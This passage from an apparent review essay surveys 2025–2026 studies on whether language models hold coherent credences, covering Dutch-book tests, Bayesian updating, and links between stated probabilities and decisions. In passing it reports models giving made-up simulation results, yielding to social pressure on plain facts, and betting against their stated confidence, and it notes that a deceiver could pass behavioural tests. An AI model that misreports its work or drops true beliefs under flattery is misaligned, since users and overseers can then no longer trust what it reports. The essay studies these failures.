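| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 0.74 | 66.5% | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, written number | 0.122 | 1.05 | 11.9% | 47 | 10 |

Qwen leans towards "no" when Li and colleagues read its tokens and towards "yes" when they read its written numbers. They conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the method of reading. The written numbers are also very coarse, and 70% of them are either 0.05 or 0.95. Two such numbers usually add up to exactly 1, but if both are 0.95, the sum is 0.9 too high. Qwen's written numbers are therefore incoherent less often than Jev's probabilities but have a larger average error.

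A system that always answers near 0 or 1 has less room for small errors, so it can look coherent just by being confident. To check for this, Li and colleagues compared only the pairs in which Jev and Qwen's first token gave similar probabilities to the label. Jev's average error fell to 0.028, while Qwen's was still 0.257. They also sent every question twice and found that noise explained only part of Jev's incoherence. The variation between repeats would account for an error of about 0.013, a fifth of the one they found. Jev's errors were larger on uncertain cases, averaging 0.142 when its probability for the label was within 0.2 of one half and 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 away.

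GPT-5 did almost perfectly on a similar test. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave it questions that 553 Americans had answered shortly before the 2020 presidential election, such as how likely Trump was to win Ohio. Each run gave GPT-5 one participant's age, gender, education and home state, followed by 78 questions, for a total of 43,134 answers. The sum of GPT-5's probabilities for Trump and for Biden winning the same state differed from 1 by an average of 0.00004, compared with 0.248 for the human participants.

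However, GPT-5 could see its last seven answers. The six questions about single states came first, so when it reached Biden's chances in Ohio, it could still see any earlier answer about Trump's chances there and pass the test by subtracting from 100. It doesn't seem to have recited the election result, which it was instructed to ignore, since it gave Trump the better chance in Georgia, where Biden won.

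### Conjunctions, disjunctions and lists of options

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone, and at least one of them is at least as likely to happen as either alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A) ≤ P(A or B).

People often break these rules. In the election data, 58.5% of people's answers about conjunctions gave the combination a higher probability than one of its parts, compared with 18.8% of GPT-5's. For disjunctions, 57.5% of people's answers and 18.7% of GPT-5's gave the combination a lower probability than one of its parts. More than a third of people's conjunction errors put the combination above both parts, which GPT-5 almost never did. The error rates count errors of any size, and most of GPT-5's were small.

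GPT-5 broke these rules much more often than the rule for negation. One possible reason is that its answers about single states had dropped out of the seven-answer window by the time it reached most of the combinations, so it had to match those answers without access to them.

If exactly one of several options must be true, their probabilities should add up to 1. When Li and colleagues asked Jev about each of the three labels separately, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. The cause was an excess of about 0.047 on each label. Checking a label against its negation counts this excess once, while adding up all three labels counts it three times. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people, whose probabilities for a claim and its negation come closer to adding up to 1 than their probabilities for three or more options. Qwen's first-token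 probabilities for the three labels erred in the opposite direction, adding up to 0.71 on average.

Jev can also answer a single question about which of the three labels applies. The system forces the three probabilities to add up to 1. On average, they differ by 0.091 from the probabilities Jev gives for the same labels in yes-or-no questions, so a threshold set using one type of question will give inconsistent decisions when applied to the other.

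### Total probability and Bayes' theorem

The law of total probability breaks down the probability of an event according to whether some other event happens. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B,

P(A) = P(A | B) P(B) + P(A | not B) P(not B).

If rain is 90% likely when a weather front arrives and 30% likely otherwise, and the front has an even chance of arriving, then rain must be 60% likely by the law of total probability. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses a version of this law to test models' stated probabilities. It also points out that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that don't fit together, as Ruth did when her credences that a bridge would open and that it would not added up to 1.3.

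*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies a related requirement to a model's own answers. The model answers a multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Seeing its own answer shouldn't change its probabilities on average, a requirement called the martingale property. Suppose the model gives option A 0.6 and option B 0.4. If the probability of A rises to 0.7 after the model picks A, it has to fall to 0.45 after the model picks B to keep the average at 0.6. In the experiments, the property failed because the probabilities drifted over the early answers.

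Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change that new evidence should make. It is easiest to use with odds, the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' token probabilities change as the theorem requires. In one example, a speaker says that her favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." They measured the probability the model assigns to each name before and after the evidence, and the probability it assigns to the evidence after each name. These probabilities give the change in odds that the theorem requires and the change that the model makes. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation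 between the two changes, calculated on a log scale over 6,460 combinations of names, evidence and earlier conversation.

Every model tested had a positive correlation coefficient. The listed examples range from 0.477 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters to 0.743 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion. But a correlation doesn't show whether the updates are large enough, so a model that always moved half as far as it should could still have a perfect score. All the models moved too little, and even the Qwen model moved only about 0.48 times as far as it should have. If the evidence is four times as likely for Austen as for Shakespeare, even odds should become 4 to 1 for Austen, or 80%. Moving 0.48 times as far on the log-odds scale gives about 2 to 1, or 66%.

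It is also debatable whether these numbers are credences. The model is predicting what a stranger will write about her favourite author, and Imran and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may be a poor guide to the beliefs that would matter for action. *BASIL* (2025) uses stated probabilities instead. It compares the probability a model states after seeing some evidence with the one Bayes' theorem implies, given the probability the model stated beforehand. The paper calls the stated numbers the model's beliefs without assuming they match anything inside the model.

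Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared models with an ideal Bayesian player in two games. In Twenty Questions, the model tries to guess an animal. It judges how well each candidate fits each answer, and separately how well each candidate fits all the answers so far. If the model applies Bayes' theorem, its overall judgments should follow from the individual ones. In ProteinWorld, the prompt describes eight invented classes of protein and gives the prior probability of each class and the likelihood of each result of six experiments, so the model only has to calculate with the probabilities it is given.

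Filbry and colleagues ran each game 40 times with each model. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' probabilities were far from the Bayesian answer after a few pieces of evidence. By the end, their probability for the correct answer was more than 30 percentage points below the ideal player's.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* that, depending on how models take in evidence, they either update almost exactly by Bayes' theorem or seem to use a learned shortcut. The shortcuts often did better on the final task than exact Bayesian calculation. This can happen when the model's own probabilities are inaccurate, because Bayes' theorem passes their errors on to the answer. Filbry and colleagues may have found the opposite because their games provide better inputs. ProteinWorld gives the true probabilities, and most models correctly answer questions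 such as whether a dolphin swims.

### A Dutch book against a language model

The tests so far check one rule at a time, while de Finetti's betting test covers all the rules at once.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied this test to forecasts of stock returns. They showed each model the previous 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock, measured in standard deviations, and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. With four basic ranges, there are 14 events to ask about. They asked each question in a separate session and covered 15 models and 100 stock-date pairs.

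In one especially incoherent case, a model gave these probabilities:

- 0.4000 that the price would fall by up to one standard deviation.
- 0.3833 that it would stay the same or rise by less than one standard deviation.
- 0.8167 that it would do one or the other.

The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, so they should be higher or the last one should be lower. Suppose an opponent can trade tickets with the model at prices equal to its probabilities. She buys one ticket on each of the first two events for a total of 0.7833 and sells the model a ticket on the combined event for 0.8167, which puts her 0.0334 ahead.

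| Next day's price | Her two tickets pay | She pays out on the ticket she sold | Her profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls by up to one standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 0.0334 |
| Stays the same or rises by less than one | 1 | 1 | 0.0334 |
| Moves further in either direction | 0 | 0 | 0.0334 |

The model loses 0.0334 whatever the price does. Andrews and Sarkar limit the total stake to 1, so the opponent trades a third of each ticket and wins 0.0111. If all three probabilities change by the same amount, 0.0111 is also the smallest change that makes them consistent. Raising each of the first two and lowering the last by this amount makes both sides equal about 0.8056.

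The average guaranteed profit was lowest for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at 0.0021, and highest for Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.1994. To be coherent, GPT-OSS-120B needed to change its probabilities by at most about 0.2 percentage points on average, which few users would notice, while Mistral Small needed to change at least one by about 20. Rounding can't explain even the lower figure, because it could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. Randomness explains little of that figure, since 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs.

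#### Changing the prompt

GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became significantly less coherent when the prompt included the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" or a remark about having had coffee. Incoherence increased most when the user expressed optimism or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Irrelevant details could multiply the guaranteed profit by about ten. An anchor like the gut feeling would make forecasts less coherent if it pulled every answer towards 0.7, because an event and its complement can't both be 70% likely.

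Adding the stock's past frequencies to the prompt made the forecasts more coherent. Telling the model to count those frequencies itself and then adjust them by judgment made the forecasts much less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared.

They also asked about pairs of stocks. By the law of total probability, the chance that stock A falls sharply is the sum of the chances that it does so while stock B ends up in each of its four ranges. They compared sets of eight questions that contained a complete sum of this kind with sets of eight that didn't. The guaranteed profit was 0.00097 higher for the sets with a complete sum, and 0.0021 higher in a similar test with two days instead of two stocks. Part of the difference is inevitable, because a complete sum adds an exact equation, which even a small error in any of the numbers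 breaks.

Filbry and colleagues also found that sharing a conversation helps. They built 30 sets of questions about future events from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench, such as whether a Spider-Man film would score at least 95% on a review site. Each set tested one of three rules:

- Two descriptions of the same event should have the same probability.
- The probabilities of all the alternatives should add up to 1.
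- A broad event should be at least as likely as a narrower one within it.

For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half the sets allowed a Dutch book when the questions were asked in separate chats. When the questions were asked in a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These shares don't show how large the guaranteed losses are.

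#### Distance from coherence inside the model

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measured incoherence in 12 models using probes instead of the models' answers. Probes are small classifiers trained to read some quantity from a network's internal activations. The probes here estimated how likely a model takes a statement to be true, false or neither, and did the same for conditionals such as "Given that Paris is in France, Oslo is in Norway."

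In the three-valued logic used for the test, a conditional can be true only if its second part is true, so it can't be more likely than that part. Few of the probability estimates met this and the other requirements exactly, but the median changes needed to reach the nearest coherent probabilities were modest, between 0.015 and 0.062 across questions about cities, medicines and word meanings.

Some of this coherence may come from the probe for conditionals rather than the models, because Dies and colleagues trained that probe on labels from the same logic they used to test for coherence. Their figures also aren't comparable to the Dutch-book profits, because they are averages of the changes to several numbers rather than the largest change.

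### Capability and step-by-step reasoning

Larger models usually did better in these studies. In the experiment with favourite authors, the coefficient rose with size in all five model families, with one exception among the GPT-2 models. Across models, its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906. These models were trained only to predict text, and the largest had about 15 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for today's much larger chatbots.

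Imran and colleagues contrast their result with that of Fluri and colleagues, who found GPT-4 no more consistent with Bayes' theorem than GPT-3.5, though it did better on other consistency checks. Imran and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the measures, because Fluri and colleagues added up the sizes of errors, which may penalise models that make more confident predictions.

Among recent models, more coherent forecasters also tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar ranked their 15 models by guaranteed profit and by Brier score, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.91. They report that Paleka and colleagues (2025), who checked forecasts against a selection of consistency rules, also found a positive relationship. Some link is expected because, for any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set with a lower total Brier loss whatever happens.

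GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was more coherent than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both from 2026, as measured by its lower guaranteed profit. Its lead may not hold in other tests, since Andrews and Sarkar tested only share prices and used each provider's default reasoning setting. The models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. Guaranteed profits varied by a factor of about 100, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

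Step-by-step reasoning helps a lot when the model has everything it needs in one prompt. Filbry and colleagues tested three models with and without it. In ProteinWorld, reasoning brought the models' probabilities close to the exact Bayesian answer, and most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. In Twenty Questions, reasoning improved all three models, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

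Reasoning alone wasn't enough for a harder version of ProteinWorld, whose probabilities have no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation but couldn't run one, and models in this position sometimes reported made-up results. When Filbry and colleagues let Gemini run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal player.

The evidence that reasoning fixes incoherence between separate chats is weaker. Two of the three models in the ForecastBench test were reasoning models, and Dutch books were still common across chats. GPT-OSS-120B also reasons before answering, and its forecasts became less coherent when the prompt told it to follow a set reasoning procedure. None of these experiments compared the same model with and without reasoning on questions asked in separate chats, so they don't show how much reasoning would help there.

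### Coherence, calibration and belief

Developers more often report whether a model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. A model can be calibrated on every question and still be incoherent. Suppose 80% of summer days and 20% of winter days are dry, and the two seasons are equally long. A model that gives rain a probability of 0.5 every day is calibrated, because it rains on half of all days. If the model also gives "no rain" 0.8 in summer and 0.2 in winter, those answers are calibrated too. But the two probabilities sum to 1.3 on every summer day and 0.7 on every winter day, so an opponent could win 0.30 from the model each day on bets that pay 1.

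Coherence doesn't guarantee good forecasts. Li and colleagues point out that a system could pass all their tests by giving every label a probability of one third and every negation two thirds, without reading the question. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150%. A few lines of code could produce either set of answers, so coherence alone is not enough to attribute beliefs to a system. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) notes that Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as one of four conditions for attributing beliefs to a model, along with accuracy, uniformity and use.

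Incoherent answers don't prove that a model has no credences. It computes each answer from the text in front of it, so a different prompt may lead it to a different opinion. Suppose a model assigns rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.4 under one prompt, but assigns 0.5 to each under another. A researcher who asks about rain under the first prompt and no rain under the second gets a total of 1.1, although the model's credences are coherent under each prompt. A person who answered the two questions a year apart might also give probabilities that don't add up to 1. Filbry and colleagues similarly suggest that models are incoherent across chats because they have no lasting representation that all the chats share.

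A researcher could rule this out by asking both questions in the same chat, but then the model could work out its second answer by subtracting the first, as GPT-5 may have done with Trump and Biden. Li and colleagues largely avoided both problems. Their two prompts differed only in the word "not", and the model answered each without access to its other answer. But they may have measured sensitivity to wording as well as failures of logic. When they described the same event as "not X" and as "either Y or Z", Jev's probabilities differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its error of 0.064 on negation.

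## Tests of whether one belief explains what a model says and does

Someone who thinks rain is 80% likely will say so if asked, take an umbrella, and turn down an even bet that the day stays dry. If you know her credence, you can predict all three. Several recent tests of language models rest on the assumption that having a credence consists in being predictable in this way, so they compare a model's statements with its decisions as well as with each other.

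In Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's version of interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when you can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. The predictions don't have to be perfect, because people don't act perfectly on their beliefs either.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, contrast two ideas of credence. A behaviourist credence is a number that an observer can work out from an agent's choices, if those choices are consistent enough. A mentalist credence is a real state inside the agent that helps cause the choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models usually mean the mentalist kind, because these researchers hope to learn how the models process information.

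Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have mentalist credences, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. Credences might explain how a model navigates a simulated room described in text, but so might statistical patterns in language. They also doubt the usual ways of measuring credences. The percentage a model writes varies by chance, and its share of "yes" answers depends on temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Halving the temperature from its usual value of 1 turns a 70% share into about 84%. If token probabilities are used, it is unclear how to combine a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably".

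Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers both internal representations and dispositions to act. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss a view that leaves less room for models to have beliefs, on which a model is like a photocopier, passing on text whose meaning comes from the people who wrote the originals. They defend this view against the objection that models write new sentences, but think it has more trouble with what they call novel reference, where a model seems to use words to pick out something new.

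Murray Shanahan and colleagues describe chatbots as playing roles. On this view, a model might write "30%" when playing a cautious doctor and "60%" when playing a salesman, and neither number need be the system's own opinion. A behavioural test can show whether a single probability accounts for the model's answers, but it can't settle whether there is a mind behind them.

### One hidden number behind sixteen prompts

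In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) turn the interpretationist account into a statistical test. They infer one number for each case from some of a model's answers, then check whether that number predicts the model's other answers.

They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. For every case, the model answered 16 separate prompts:

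- One asked for a probability between 0 and 1.
- Two asked for a rougher judgment, either on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" or by choosing one of five probability ranges.
- One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient.
- Four told the model to act if the probability was at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%.
- Four offered a bet that would gain 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the event was true and lose 1 point otherwise.
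- Four asked for a decision when missing a true case would cost 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as much as a false alarm.

The last three groups describe the same choices in different ways. A bet that gains 4 points if an event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't is worth taking when the event is more than 20% likely. Acting is also worthwhile above 20% if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm.

Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. The 16 answers may be related only through z. Written probabilities scatter around z, and the chance of a "yes" decision rises with it:

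Odds of acting = (odds of z / odds of t)^b.

The odds of z are z/(1 − z). The threshold t is the value of z at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and b is how sharply it switches there. Each prompt has its own t and b, but all 16 share the same z. Without such a restriction, a single number could encode any behaviour.

One test is to estimate t and b for each prompt from one set of cases, then, for a new case, infer the belief z from some of the answers and predict the rest. Suppose that two decisions each have a threshold t of 0.2 and a slope b of 2, and that z is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. The model acts with probability 0.16 if z is 0.1 and 0.88 if z is 0.4. If it acts both times, the probability that z is 0.4 rises to about 0.97, and the model's written probability should be about 0.39. If it acts only once, the prediction is about 0.23.

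#### Measuring the predictions

Smolin and Wilder use the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well they predict yes-or-no answers. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the model acted had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the predictions were 0.9 and 0.4 for two patients the model screened, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three it didn't, the screened patient would have the higher prediction in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC would be 0.83. The concordance index extends this to answers with more than two values.

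These figures compare the predictions with the model's own answers, so a model that gives absurd answers about kidney disease could still get an AUC of 1. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so Smolin and Wilder also report R², the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions explain.

For highly capable models, the concordance index was between 0.8 and 0.95, and R² was between 60% and 90%. Smolin and Wilder put the AUC above 0.90 for the most capable models. Less capable models scored much lower. Neither adding a second hidden number nor allowing a more flexible relationship between z and the decisions made a detectable difference.

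The hidden number also predicted answers to kinds of prompts that were not used in fitting. Smolin and Wilder fitted the model on two of the three ways of describing the choice and predicted decisions under the third, and did the same with the three domains. For the most capable language models, the AUC stayed close to 1 and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For weaker language models, these predictions were much less accurate than the original predictions.

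Whether a model follows instructions is a stricter test than whether it is predictable. If a prompt sets the threshold at 10%, the estimated threshold t should also be about 10%. Of the three models that Smolin and Wilder plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to matching the stated threshold, ahead of Qwen3 32B and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently.

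#### The stated probability as a measurement

For the best models, a single written probability is a fairly good substitute for the hidden number. It kept over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers. For example, if all the other answers gave a concordance index of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the written probability alone would give more than 0.86. In weaker models it was a much worse summary.

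The test can miss a consistent mismatch between the probabilities a model writes and those it acts on, because the written probabilities also fix the scale of z. A model that wrote 0.4 whenever it acted as if the probability were 0.2 would still be easy to predict, and the distortion would show up only as thresholds in the wrong place. The threshold results for GPT-5.6 Terra are therefore important evidence that it acts on roughly the probabilities it writes.

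Even a perfect result would not settle whether a language model has beliefs. A simple formula that calculates risk from a patient's age and blood pressure would also pass if someone connected it to the 16 prompts. An interpretationist might accept that the formula has a very limited belief about the patient, while a mentalist would want to know whether it contains anything like a credence. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that language models have beliefs.

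#### Whose belief it is

Smolin and Wilder also ask whether a belief belongs to the model or to a particular conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five times without committing to a number, then sampled five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a single case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers that followed another, but answers from the same conversation usually predicted them better.

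This suggests that a model has a general leaning on a question but can develop a separate opinion in each conversation. It partly supports the idea that no single believer produces all the answers, although it doesn't compare different personas.

### Statements that don't match decisions

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests the stated probability without inferring a hidden one. If the stated probability is the belief behind a decision, two conditions should hold.

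First, the model's decision shouldn't reveal anything about the truth beyond what its stated probability does. Suppose that a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and diagnoses it in 40 of them. If those 40 have the disease more often than the other 60, the decisions reflect information that the 30% left out. Second, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are more valuable if the condition is present.

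The tests covered GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, usually by a modest amount. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama. On the second condition, nine combinations showed a clear upward shift, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it.

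The two conditions can refute a claim about a model's beliefs but can't prove one. A model that passes both behaves like some approximately rational agent that holds the stated belief, but a sophisticated deceiver might behave the same way.

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found much larger mismatches. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for their confidence on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them market odds and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. Each model bet on the side its confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more often than not.

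In a second experiment, models could use a search tool if they were unsure of a trivia answer. Most searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, as they should have, but for some models confidence and searching were almost unrelated.

#### Why the results differ

Differences between the models tested explain part of the disagreement. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models and Pal and colleagues tested seven, with none in common, and Smolin and Wilder's include much newer ones. Pal and colleagues found that models that did better on a task tended to be more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.51. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes acted less consistently than much smaller models.

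The results of these tests also depend on how researchers measure confidence. Pal and colleagues sometimes used the probability that the model gave to the token "T" when it could answer only "T" or "F". This probability can be close to 1 even if the model would write "70%" when asked for a number. If the market price were 0.85, a model with a credence of 0.7 would be right to bet against the event, but its bet would seem to contradict a token probability near 1.

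Written probabilities avoid this problem, but Pal and colleagues still found serious mismatches when they used them. They rate average consistency at 0.36 for written probabilities, 0.47 for token probabilities and 0.61 for repeated sampling. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the team used written probabilities for the betting and search experiments and repeated sampling only for an experiment in which users challenged the model's answers.

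The betting task also gave the models new information, the market price, and a sensible forecaster may move her credence towards it. If her credence was 0.6 and the price is 0.4, she might settle on 0.5, which would justify a smaller bet but not one in the opposite direction. Learning the price therefore doesn't easily explain bets on the wrong side.

Some cases in which a model seems to act against its belief might come from a simple mistake, such as always betting on the outcome it considers more likely. If its credence is 0.4 and a ticket costs 0.25, such a model bets against the event, although the ticket is underpriced by its own credence. Pal and colleagues would count this as acting against its belief. Smolin and Wilder's main test could still predict the decision, because it depends only on whether one hidden number is above 0.5. Pal and colleagues first checked that the models could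 bet sensibly on a fair coin, and most could, but that check can't detect this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

Smolin and Wilder's prediction test checks whether behaviour follows from a single number, while Pal and colleagues test whether it follows in the right way. The most capable models Smolin and Wilder tested seem to do fairly well on both, but only in single decisions where the prompt includes the payoffs and an instruction to reason first.

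Models may do worse if their training has given them a habit that conflicts with the stated payoffs. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) looks at questions where a wrong answer carries a penalty and a model can decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and declining scores 0. Answering is worthwhile only above 80% confidence. The models gave useful estimates of their confidence but kept answering when penalties were high, and they lost far more than they would have by applying a simple cut-off to their own estimates. In this case the stated probabilities seem to contain information that the models don't use when deciding whether to answer.

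### Answers that change under pressure

A credence should also stay the same through a conversation that provides no relevant evidence. In Pal and colleagues' third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should keep confident answers more often than uncertain ones. The models generally did this to a moderate degree. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did best, and the Gemini models were no better than the small open ones. When the open models were told to add a percentage to their answers, consistency rose by about 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 if Pal and colleagues measured confidence by repeated sampling, but hardly at all if they used token probabilities.

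Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, applied more sustained pressure. They define core beliefs as commitments that support many other beliefs and that people usually keep even when they can't answer an argument against them. They chose five candidates: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth isn't flat, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026.

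The researchers appealed to friendship, raised general doubts about knowledge, or used a model's earlier concessions against it, without offering evidence against these claims. In some conversations, the model accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after a researcher established that the two were friends and that partners should trust each other. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o at first rejected the claim that the Earth is flat, but affirmed it after the researchers questioned how a model could verify its scientific sources.

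Sokol and colleagues found conversations that led models to reverse or suspend these commitments. Some newer models kept them longer and resisted arguments that had worked on earlier models. They conclude that the five candidates weren't core beliefs under the tested conditions, but they don't conclude that the models have no core beliefs.

This evidence is weaker against credences in general. The researchers searched for any conversation that would make a model abandon its answer, so their examples don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. They also looked at what the models said rather than how they acted afterwards. If a model that had called the Earth flat still planned flights along routes that make sense only on a globe, belief in a round Earth would remain the better explanation of its behaviour. If it planned flights for a flat Earth, the conversation would have given it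 a new belief.

A model's confidence can also change without any pressure. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that every model it tested overestimated its chance of succeeding at a task, and that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. A credence that predicts a model's first decision in a long task may therefore fail to predict its later ones.

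### Three readings of varying answers

Suppose a model answers 0.55, 0.7 and 0.8 to three wordings of the same question. It might have a precise credence of about 0.68 that it reports with some noise. It might have an imprecise credence of [0.55, 0.8], with each wording eliciting a different value from that range. Or it might have no credence and be responding only to the wording each time.

The three numbers can't distinguish these possibilities, but other behaviour could. The table assumes that an agent with an imprecise credence follows gamma-maximin and considers each bet separately.

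| Test | Precise credence with noise | Imprecise credence | No credence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trading a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens | Buys below about 0.68 and sells above it | Buys below 0.55, sells above 0.8 and refuses to trade in between | No stable prices across wordings |
| Choosing between the event and a coin with a known 0.68 chance of heads | Roughly indifferent, whether betting on the event or against it | Prefers to bet on the coin both times | No stable preference |
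| Making decisions under a fourth wording, over many similar questions | The average of the first three answers predicts them well | Predictable except when the right choice depends on where in the range the probability lies | The first three answers predict them no better than chance |

A refusal to trade could also be ordinary risk aversion. A researcher could check this by offering the same prices on a coin with a known 0.68 chance of heads. A risk-averse agent would refuse some of those trades too, while a gamma-maximin agent would buy below 0.68 and sell above it. The decisions need to cover many questions, because a researcher can't tell from one question whether the model is more willing to act when it states a higher probability.

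An imprecise credence is much harder to detect if the agent follows E-admissibility, because it may then buy, sell or refuse at any price between 0.55 and 0.8. Random choices in this range can look like noise around a single number. Adding a small bonus to one option might help. An agent with a precise credence near the price should almost always take the better of two nearly equal options, while an agent with an imprecise credence could still choose either.

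Smolin and Wilder's results provide some evidence against imprecise credences in the strongest models. An interval needs two numbers, and a second hidden number didn't improve their predictions. But they didn't test an interval directly, and none of their bets paid out if the event was false.

Imprecision could also explain why weaker models are more reluctant to bet. Suppose an agent's credence that a patient has kidney disease is [0.05, 0.25]. A bet that gains 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise has a worst expected result of −0.5, so a gamma-maximin agent declines it. If a missed case counts as a loss of 9 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, the worst expected loss is 0.95 with screening and 2.25 without, so the same agent screens the patient. An agent with an exact credence who minimises expected loss would either take the bet and screen the patient, or do neither.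 Smolin and Wilder suggest that risk aversion might justify the reluctance to bet, and their data don't distinguish between the two explanations.

A third possibility, besides a single credence or none, is that each wording gives the model a different opinion, as different pieces of reasoning did in Smolin and Wilder's experiment. A researcher could test this by continuing all three conversations. If the model's decisions fit 0.55 in the first and 0.8 in the third, it has a different credence in each, and averaging them would misrepresent both.

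#### What a scoring rule would elicit

Suppose the model tries to do well under the Brier score. If its credence is 0.68 and the variation in its answers is noise, reporting 0.68 minimizes its expected loss. The noise adds about 0.011 to that loss, averaged over the three answers, and a researcher can remove most of the noise by averaging enough answers. If the model has a separate credence for each wording, the score elicits each one separately.

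If the credence is [0.55, 0.8], a gamma-maximin agent reports 0.55 however the question is worded. Answers of 0.7 and 0.8 would be evidence against this combination of credence and decision rule. Under E-admissibility, all three answers are acceptable, and together they imply that the credal set spans at least 0.55 to 0.8.

If the model has no credence, the score measures only how good a forecast the made-up number is.

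It is also unclear whether telling a model about a score gives it any incentive. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* compared ordinary requests for a probability with requests stating that the answer would be scored by squared error. Mentioning the score changed the answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 about as much as repeating the same prompt did, but it changed Llama's considerably more. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 may already have been reporting their credences, or the mention of a score may have had no effect on them.

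## Searches for credences in a model's activations

A score gives a language model no obvious reason to be honest, because the model can't spend a reward and may not be motivated by one. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes looking for beliefs inside the model instead. Researchers can read and change any number a model computes, which nobody can do with a person. On this representational account, a model has a credence only if some internal state encodes it and the model uses that state to produce its output, whereas on the behavioural account being predictable is enough.

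A language model turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in a series of steps called layers. A probe takes one of these lists and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add the results and map the total to that range. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe's output depends on how far along that direction the list lies.

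### Four conditions for a belief

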